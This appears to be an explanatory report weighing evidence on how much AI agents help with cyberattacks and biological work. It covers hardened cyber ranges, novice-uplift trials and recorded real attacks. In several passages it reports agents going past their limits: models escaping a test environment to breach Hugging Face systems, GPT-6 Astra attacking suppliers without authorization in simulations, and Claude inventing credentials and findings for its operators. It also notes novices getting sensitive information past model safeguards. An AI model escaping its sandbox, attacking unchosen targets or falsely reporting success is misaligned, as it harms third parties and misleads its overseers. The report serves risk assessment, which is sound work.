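AISI also estimates time horizons for cybersecurity, much as METR does for software. It uses shorter, self-contained tasks in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in one system. A task's length is the time an expert takes to complete it. AISI used recorded times for just over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. The time horizon it reports is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

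In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and this estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap on tokens.

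These results are harder for the sceptic to discount than a 50% horizon, because they show rapid progress at a stricter standard. On OpenAI's internal research work, by contrast, the estimated 80% horizon barely changed between March and October 2026. AISI's sample of six tasks is small, however, and it had few measurements of how long experts took to complete them. No task was long enough to show where the newest models' reliability begins to fall.

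Mythos Preview never failed the 8-to-12-hour tasks, but one version completed the 20-hour corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. Length may explain part of this, but the range also requires the agent to combine many different tasks across many machines. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, designed its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around this problem. It found that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they caused. This is some of the most direct support for the sceptic's view of why agents fail, and it suggests that results on separate tasks can overstate an agent's ability to carry out a whole operation.

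### A chatbot in 2025 and an agent in 2026

The ranges show what an agent can do alone, but they don't test the sceptic's conclusion that agents add less than advice does. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, comes closest to comparing the two. It used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the attacker has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data.

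In RAND's earlier study, novices and more technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity, had eight hours to attempt the challenges with the help of leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots produced no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

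The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and intervened only when programs stopped responding. A novice could probably do the same, so an agent's need for occasional human help is less of an obstacle than it would be if someone had to diagnose a subtle mistake in the attack.

AI advice produced little measurable gain in the 2025 experiment, while letting an AI agent do the work produced a very large gain in 2026. This seems to be the opposite of what the sceptic's argument predicts. But the 2026 agent also used newer models than those that advised the 2025 participants, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of letting AI do the work from the effect of a better model.

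Separating these effects would require one test that gives novices advice from a 4.6-generation chatbot and another that runs the August 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. AISI's results suggest that the model's generation matters a lot even when the kind of help stays the same. With the same token budget, agents completed about 11 steps of the corporate range with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 16 with Opus 4.6, released three months later.

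RAND's researchers also operated Claude Code themselves, so the result does not measure how many novices could install it and use it well. The gain from advice in the earlier study was not statistically significant, but the study could have missed a modest benefit. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Each challenge took the agent less than an hour, so the experiment is better evidence about single stages of an attack than about a long operation.

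The confound matters less for judging the present danger than for deciding between the two sides' theories, because someone with access to a 2026 agent gets both the newer model and the execution. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI's early ranges had deliberately vulnerable machines, and by mid-2026 the best models could complete them so often that the results no longer showed which models were better attackers. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered parts and much stronger security controls than the early ranges, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The agent is told to gain administrative control of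 the research systems, but not how to do it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
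|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

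The two models had no failures in 23 completed runs, most of which lasted many hours. Unlike a result of 3 in 10, this meets the ordinary meaning of "reliably". AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, also bears on recovery, describing how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "built or repaired their own tools". The February 2026 finding no longer describes the best models on a simulated network without human defenders.

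GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the range, while the newer model succeeded in every run. If occasional random slips had been the older model's main obstacle, some of its runs should have succeeded. More likely, it lacked an ability that the range required. The same all-or-nothing pattern appears in METR's data. This pattern also means that 23 successes against one network are strong evidence of consistency on that network, but much weaker evidence of what share of other networks the newer model could breach.

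Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a wider range of targets. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). GPT-6 Astra failed most of these challenges even though it had succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy.

The Zero Energy result also has an important flaw. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they did not have to break in from outside, although they still had no login credentials. AISI plans to correct this and to test agents from starting points both outside and inside the network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on them, but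 the unintended access made the test easier.

OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity in September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. The threshold concerns whether a model can independently develop and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI's researchers concluded that the Zero Energy results supported this classification for both Astra models. This is some outside support for OpenAI's judgement, but the test network was only partly protected because nobody was monitoring it.

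AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed help and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone who could retry freely might eventually get an answer, just as they might eventually get an unreliable agent to succeed, but OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. That protection may not last, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027.

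### Defenders, unfamiliar systems and real consequences

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, and AISI does not penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. Detection could stop even an agent that never makes a technical mistake. As an invented example, if each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and shut the agent out, such an agent would finish 19% of the time, or 72% of the time if the chance were 1% per step.

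GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team most of a day to respond, but a team that checks its alarms once a week would be far too late. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the results are not evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided (Help Net Security).

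*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides some early evidence on how well active defenders can stop an attacking agent. It tested the agent on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Without a defender, the better of two sessions lasted 4 hours and 11 minutes, and the agent gained full control of 11 of the 13 machines it had found. In other tests, AI defenders kept the attacker from reaching any of its targets, and one defensive set-up did this at a fraction of another's cost. The undefended result was probably easier to achieve than it sounds, because the network contained malware and other traces of an earlier intrusion, according to *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which used the same network. The experiments date from April, months before Astra, so they do not show that similar defenders would stop the newest models.

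Real networks are also less familiar and less orderly than a range. Zero Energy has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, any of which could confuse an agent or give it an easier way in. AISI also tried frontier models on a staging copy of its own research platform, which was not built as a test. AISI reports that every model found problems worth fixing. Agents can therefore find weaknesses that nobody planted, at least in tests authorised by the system's owner.

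Mistakes have few consequences on a cyber range, but on a real network a careless command could crash a system the attacker needs or destroy the data they came for. An agent may also attack targets that its user did not choose. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks endanger the public, but they could also expose an attacker who wanted to attack a single target quietly.

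The ranges are also short compared with the largest real operations, which can take an expert weeks or months of guided effort, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would also have to turn network access into enormous physical or economic damage. Cooling Tower comes closest to testing this, because its target is industrial machinery. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range's seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts, with no defenders present.

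## Biology: trials with people and tests of agents

An agent can attack a computer network entirely from a computer, but a biological project also needs a person or robot to handle living material in a laboratory. An agent's score on a computer test therefore covers only part of the biological work. For this reason, most biology trials have measured information uplift. Other tests give agents separate computer tasks and compare their results with those of trained biologists.

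### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants were not taught the techniques, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so these cannot explain the result.

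The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Models seemed to help more with cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

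So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Given the internet-only group's completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

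Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a modest loss to a large gain, but they put the probability of a gain at about 85%. Participants with models also tended to get further before they failed, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

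Gains can compound across stages, just as errors do. A gain of 1.4 times that applied independently to each of three stages would nearly triple a person's chance of finishing. The trial showed no sign of an effect that large. For the three core tasks together, the estimated gain in the pooled analysis was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that interval, about 85% of novices with models would still have failed.

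The models' mistakes were part of the problem. In molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without but chose the right ones no more often, because the models frequently recommended wrong ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and also found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

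Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models came to think that models would have helped them more. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

This complicates the sceptic's claim that information adds more than an unreliable agent's work does. The trial shows that errors can also limit how much advice helps. It cannot show which kind of help adds more, because it did not give anyone an agent.

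### What smaller trials can show

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a bigger difference among far fewer people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory biology experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time.

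The gap after a second attempt is unclear. The paper gives totals of four out of five with the model and three out of five without it, but its account of each attempt adds up to only two out of five without it. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift and do not claim to have measured its size.

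UK AISI drew a more worrying conclusion from its own laboratory studies, whose findings appeared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that novices who could consult a language model were able to complete difficult laboratory work, and that models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. Success with a model does not by itself show uplift, since some novices in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded with only the internet. But it is evidence against the view that laboratory work is out of reach for anyone without training.

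Small trials can also be too reassuring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise, with no laboratory work, in which novices used either the developer's new Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but there were few participants and one extreme result. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The exercise offers little support for that conclusion because it compared the models only with each other, so it can't show whether either helps more than the internet alone.

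*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to state what a trial is too small to show. It also warns that people in the group without AI may use it anyway, at home or through a search engine, which would make the model look less helpful than it is. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people in the internet-only group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

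### When models do better without the person

Novices gained much more from models in a study of computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and longer problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. The models were from about the same generation as those in Hong and colleagues' trial. Novices who used them were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

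Novices' scores may have risen by less than a factor of 4.16. The largest improvement Zhang and colleagues describe on any one benchmark is about fourfold, so the average improvement in scores can hardly be larger. The 4.16 may be the ratio of the odds of a right answer with models to the odds without them. In that case, a novice who scored 20% without models would score about 51% with them, or about two and a half times as much.

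Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with models outscored the experts on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain some of the novices' advantage.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. One study marked answers, while the other checked what people had produced in a laboratory. Still, they conclude from the wider literature that AI helps mainly with digital work, and these two studies fit that pattern.

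Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices they were supposed to help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems, experts averaged 22% and novices with models 28%, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper puts the latest models alone at 55% to 61%, but the novices did not have those models. A fairer comparison is with a model of the period, the best one in the original test, which scored 43.8% according to Chan and colleagues. Novices with models scored more than a third lower than that.

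Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices did not know how to get the best from the models. They may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. This matters for the idea that a person can step in when an agent fails, because a novice may add new errors where a skilled supervisor would catch the agent's.

It also means that information uplift can understate what a model could contribute by doing the work itself. On computer tasks, handing the whole job to a model may help a novice more than getting advice from it. This agrees with RAND's results in cybersecurity, where an agent quickly solved challenges that novices with chatbots had almost never solved. In a laboratory, though, the novice still has to do the physical work unless a robot does it.

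### Agents on separate pieces of the work

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three computer tasks from molecular biology. Two have well-documented methods, and the third has no published method. Biologists who could program and had a PhD or similar experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI. Answers could earn partial credit, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the agent succeeded 75% of the time.

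| Task | Experts' average score | Agents' scores | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented task | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Second documented task, writing code for a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Task with no published method | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |

Every model with a score beat the median expert. The other four models refused all or nearly all requests on the undocumented task. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals from the scores, which makes sense for estimating what an agent could do without safeguards.

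The comparison probably overstates the agents' ability relative to the biologists'. All three tasks required programming, and some biologists lost marks through coding errors on work they might normally have done with ready-made design software. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the undocumented task may be the most relevant to security. The experts were most competitive on that task, which depended more on biological creativity.

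Some agents were also very consistent. Two models earned full marks on the robot task in all ten runs, although ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, by acribbs, describes an Anthropic case study in which leading models were less consistent, retrieving the same dataset in three different ways on three identical runs.

Liu and colleagues repeated the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model wrote the code, and a human assistant loaded it. When the robot's software rejected the code, the assistant passed the error message back, and the model fixed the problem in one revision. All three experiments succeeded. The model had done worse in simulation, perhaps because it did not always check its work there, although it had the software to do so.

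In this case a person recovered from the error without needing to understand it, because the robot's software reported what was wrong. A biological step may fail without any such report.

The benchmark also tested each task separately, so it does not show how often an agent would fail if it had to use its own earlier results. SecureBio describes AI as "stopping short of automating the pathway end-to-end, at least for now" and notes that the test leaves out many technical and logistical barriers.

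RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents could choose suitable biological software and begin to use it. The agents could manage these first interactions, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. The test covered only the early stages, and RAND recommends further tests of what agents can design. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests that agents may be able to coordinate several such programs across larger projects "in the near future".

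Agents still fail often on harder analysis. The biology software company LatchBio tested 22 combinations of model and scaffolding on questions about interpreting biological data, in 7,326 runs. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, reached the right result 50.3% of the time. If refusals count as failures, Grok 4.6 did best, at 44.1%.

*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026), a review of how researchers test bioinformatics agents, explains that an agent can give a plausible final answer even when its analysis was unsuitable or a tool failed. It recommends examining the whole run, including whether the agent recovered from failures. It also finds that most benchmarks measure computational skill and do not show whether a result would hold up in an experiment. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can do the digital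 work, but weaker evidence that the work would be useful in a laboratory.

### Physical skill or unreliable help

Many biologists think a novice's main obstacle is a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly biological agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that it is essential to know why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, and that people cannot learn this from textbooks alone. If that is right, a novice with a more reliable AI agent would still be unable to do much of the work.

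The laboratory trials give this view some support. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. While designing their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

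Critics answer that people overestimate this barrier. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis arguing that trials like Hong's understate the risk, and that current models can accurately guide a user through demanding laboratory work. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee success, because the user still has to follow it. But critics can also point to Hong's trial, where more than half of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

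The novices had more trouble with molecular cloning, where the models gave wrong answers to questions that were largely about analysing data and choosing materials. Unreliable information therefore limited the novices in that trial, as did any lack of physical skill. The scores on ABC-Bench suggest that newer models make fewer such mistakes, at least where good methods are already published. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would show how much of the novices' difficulty was due to the 2025 models.

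Robots could remove some of the physical barrier. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. With so many experiments, one failure matters little, and the results can guide the next attempt. But few people have access to such a laboratory, and its staff may notice what a customer is trying to make.

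Physical work and unreliability are hard to separate as limits, because physical work makes errors harder to recover from and so raises the reliability that an agent needs. An agent helping somebody with a well-equipped robotic laboratory may find a fault in its plan within days, but the same fault could end the project of a novice who has materials for only one attempt.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask participants to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a novice starting from nothing would face more obstacles than the trial tested. But the participants worked alone for four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. A determined group might have more time and could share the work.

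Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices do. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong group to study, and that help for experts matters more for the largest risks. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Well-resourced groups may gain relatively less, since they can already do much of the work, but a small improvement could be more dangerous in their hands.

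The historical record is little help in deciding between these views. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an agent has independently started a biological weapons project or carried out its physical stages. But successful biological attacks were already extremely rare before capable agents existed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to cause such harm seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. AI could give more of them the expertise, even if no agent ever completed a project alone.

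### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide what protection its models need against this kind of misuse. CB-1 concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) traces the company's results in trials that scored written laboratory protocols. In May 2025, protocols written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached CB-1, so as a precaution it treated the model as if it had.

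Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied scores by 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance, and the case for ruling out CB-2 became less clear. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, partly because Opus 4.6 made more critical errors.

The ratio of people's scores with a model to their scores without it is an awkward measure of danger. If people already earn more than half the available marks without the model, no model can double their score. An average score can also hide the errors that matter most. A protocol with nine correct steps and one badly wrong step may score well and still fail in the laboratory.

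In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model can reach CB-1 without being able to carry out a project from start to finish, because the threshold concerns how much the model helps people. The judgement roughly fits the results of ABC-Bench, where agents did best on tasks with published methods and worst on the one task without a published method. However, a single task is weak evidence about how well agents could help with a novel weapon.

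## What recorded attacks show

Nobody has publicly documented an agent carrying out a biological attack, but people have used agents to attack real computer networks since at least 2025. AI developers, security companies and journalists have described some of these attacks, several of them from the attackers' own logs. The logs record things that a simulated network cannot, such as whether anyone responded to a clumsy intruder and what the attacker gained.

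### An espionage campaign with invented findings

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic believes the attackers were sponsored by the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them and took private data.

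People chose the targets and built the software that directed the agent. The agent then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. If those percentages measure labour, an hour of human work accomplished five to ten times as much as it would have without AI. They don't measure difficulty, and a decision that takes little time, such as which target to choose or whether to go on, may still determine the result.

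Claude sometimes reported login details that did not exist, or presented public information as a secret it had obtained. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The agent returned to its operators for review at various points, so they presumably had to spot the false claims. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary by outside academics, suggests that false claims of success may explain why so few of the attacks worked. That is possible, but the attackers also chose targets that were probably better defended than most, which alone could explain the low success rate.

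People set the strategy and an agent did the technical work, which closely matches the division of labour in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic cut the operation short by banning the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. It could do this because the attackers were using a model on its servers.

### What attackers of different skill got from agents

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a much less capable attacker. In June 2026, researchers at OALABS analysed more than 1,000 of his sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out what to look for, write the necessary programs and collect the data. OALABS concluded that the agent did much of the technical work he seemed unable to do himself. This is execution uplift for a novice, which is hard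 to reconcile with the view that only experts can get useful work out of an error-prone agent.

The sessions average about 70 per company breached. This is a poor measure of how often the agents failed, because one job can take several sessions and he also used the agents for other things, including editing his CV, which gave his full name and location. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but OALABS found no sign in the logs that he made money from it.

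In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent scanned more than 460 targets and the attacker breached at least three, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). The agent found targets and started attacks by itself, but Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to manual work. The operation was discovered because the agent exposed its own working files. The formulas for compounding errors leave out such mistakes, which can lead investigators to the attacker even if they don't stop the task.

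An attack on Taiwan in the same month apparently needed less human help. The security company Dream told the Financial Times that when one line of attack failed, the tool sent another agent to research a new one (Paganini, *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*). If so, the tool recovered from a failure without a person, though the evidence comes from a company that sells cyber defence.

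Security researchers at Cisco Talos recount that in the Hugging Face incident, also in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an authorised test with relaxed safeguards and broke into another company's live systems without direction from a malicious user. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with its public models, according to CultureAI's *the rise of rogue ai agents*.

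The Aur0ra gang, a group of Russian-speaking extortionists, controlled its agent much more closely. In August, Reuters reported on 28 chat sessions from April and May between the gang and the agent in Cursor, a programming tool. The gang gave short orders, and the agent carried out hundreds of operations in attacks on seven companies. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was only 16 minutes. An agent with a horizon that short can still be useful to someone who chooses each next step.

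Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, the company that found the logs, said the agent "probably" made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. At that rate, the gang attacked seven companies in the time it would otherwise have needed for about five. This is a modest gain for people who could already do the work. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins, or whether the gang had stolen data from every victim. At least one victim appeared on the gang's leak site, which usually means it did not pay.

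Cisco Talos compared a wider range of attackers, using logs left on computers where they had run AI tools. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced programs that worked but did little, and could not improve them. Skilled attackers built systems that could run an operation from start to finish unattended, and one such system led to a series of break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia.

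One man in the logs knew a great deal about bulk email but little about programming. He had an AI system build and run a mass-mailing operation, sometimes with instructions as brief as "u do it". He could tell when a result made no sense, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, but he had to rely on the AI to find and fix the fault. His messages failed a standard authenticity check throughout the period the logs cover, and much of the AI's work went into repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

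Another operator, whom Talos judged to have junior-to-intermediate security skills, had the AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website. None worked. When the first attempts failed, he asked for bigger batches and another username. More attempts took him almost no effort, but they were no use without a better idea of what to try.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, question whether technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk an attacker poses. They work at Anthropic and draw on a year of the company's investigations. The OALABS case gives them some support, since a man with little skill got into 14 companies. Talos inferred the attackers' skill from the same logs it used to judge their results, which could make the link between skill and results look stronger than it is. The two views can both be right if skill now matters less for breaking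 in than for using the access afterwards.

### More than 1,200 websites for about $5,000

Several attacks in the autumn of 2026 used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. A user gives it a goal, and the agents share what they find as they work towards it. Cairn's author says it was not designed for hacking.

In September, Gambit described an attacker who had used Cairn and two similar programs against online shops. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that at least 27 companies were breached, while Reuters reports 25. According to Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, a Swedish news report, the attacker targeted up to 100 companies over five days, so roughly one in four attacks succeeded. The attacker stole more than 600,000 unexpired card records, one of the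 largest concrete harms in any of these cases. Gambit's researchers thought few human attackers would have stayed this patient and persistent in this kind of attack.

NorForge, another security company, documented a larger campaign the following month. Its researcher Snorre Fagerland had been searching the internet for Cairn installations left open by mistake. He found about two dozen that attackers were using, and could watch the agents at work. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) quotes NorForge's description of this as an "unusually detailed view" of how attackers choose targets and direct agents.

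The busiest attacker, who wrote in Chinese, started on 25 September and mainly targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reported that by mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. NorForge sorted the activity it saw into three clusters, and this attacker's cluster accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*.

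The attacker outlined a preferred approach in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents did almost everything else. Successful break-ins took just under 23 hours on average, and one project ran for more than five days. A hundred successes at 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours, but the campaign had lasted only about three weeks, or roughly 500 hours. On average, four or five of the attacks that eventually succeeded were under way at any moment, in addition to those that failed, which is more than one person could have carried out alone.

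About nine in ten tasks failed, and there was little sign of anyone correcting the agents. In at least one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they changed course on their own. They searched for related systems, found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said he had assumed such agents would need at least some supervision. If he is right that these intrusions ran from start to finish without any, the *International AI Safety Report* can no longer base its finding partly on the absence of such attacks.

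Fagerland put the cost of the AI at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian news report, gives NorForge's estimate as about $5 per task, including tasks that failed or ended early. At a 10% success rate, that is also $50 per successful break-in. But according to *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, NorForge had no usage data, and its figure leaves out the attacker's other expenses.

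The number of successes is also uncertain. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, and two smaller businesses confirmed the attacker had got in. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions", and the engine manufacturer Cummins was looking into a report about a supplier's website. Most of the others did not reply to Reuters. If the agents wrongly reported success at 2% of the sites they failed to breach, more than 20 of 100 reported break-ins would be false.

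Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, if any. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the attacker probably wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems so they could steal money later. The known harm is small for a campaign that reached so many companies, but it could have grown if nobody had found the open control panels.

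### Chosen targets and persistent agents

The NorForge attacker could move on whenever a site proved difficult. In two cases from November 2026, the attackers seem to have cared more about whom they attacked.

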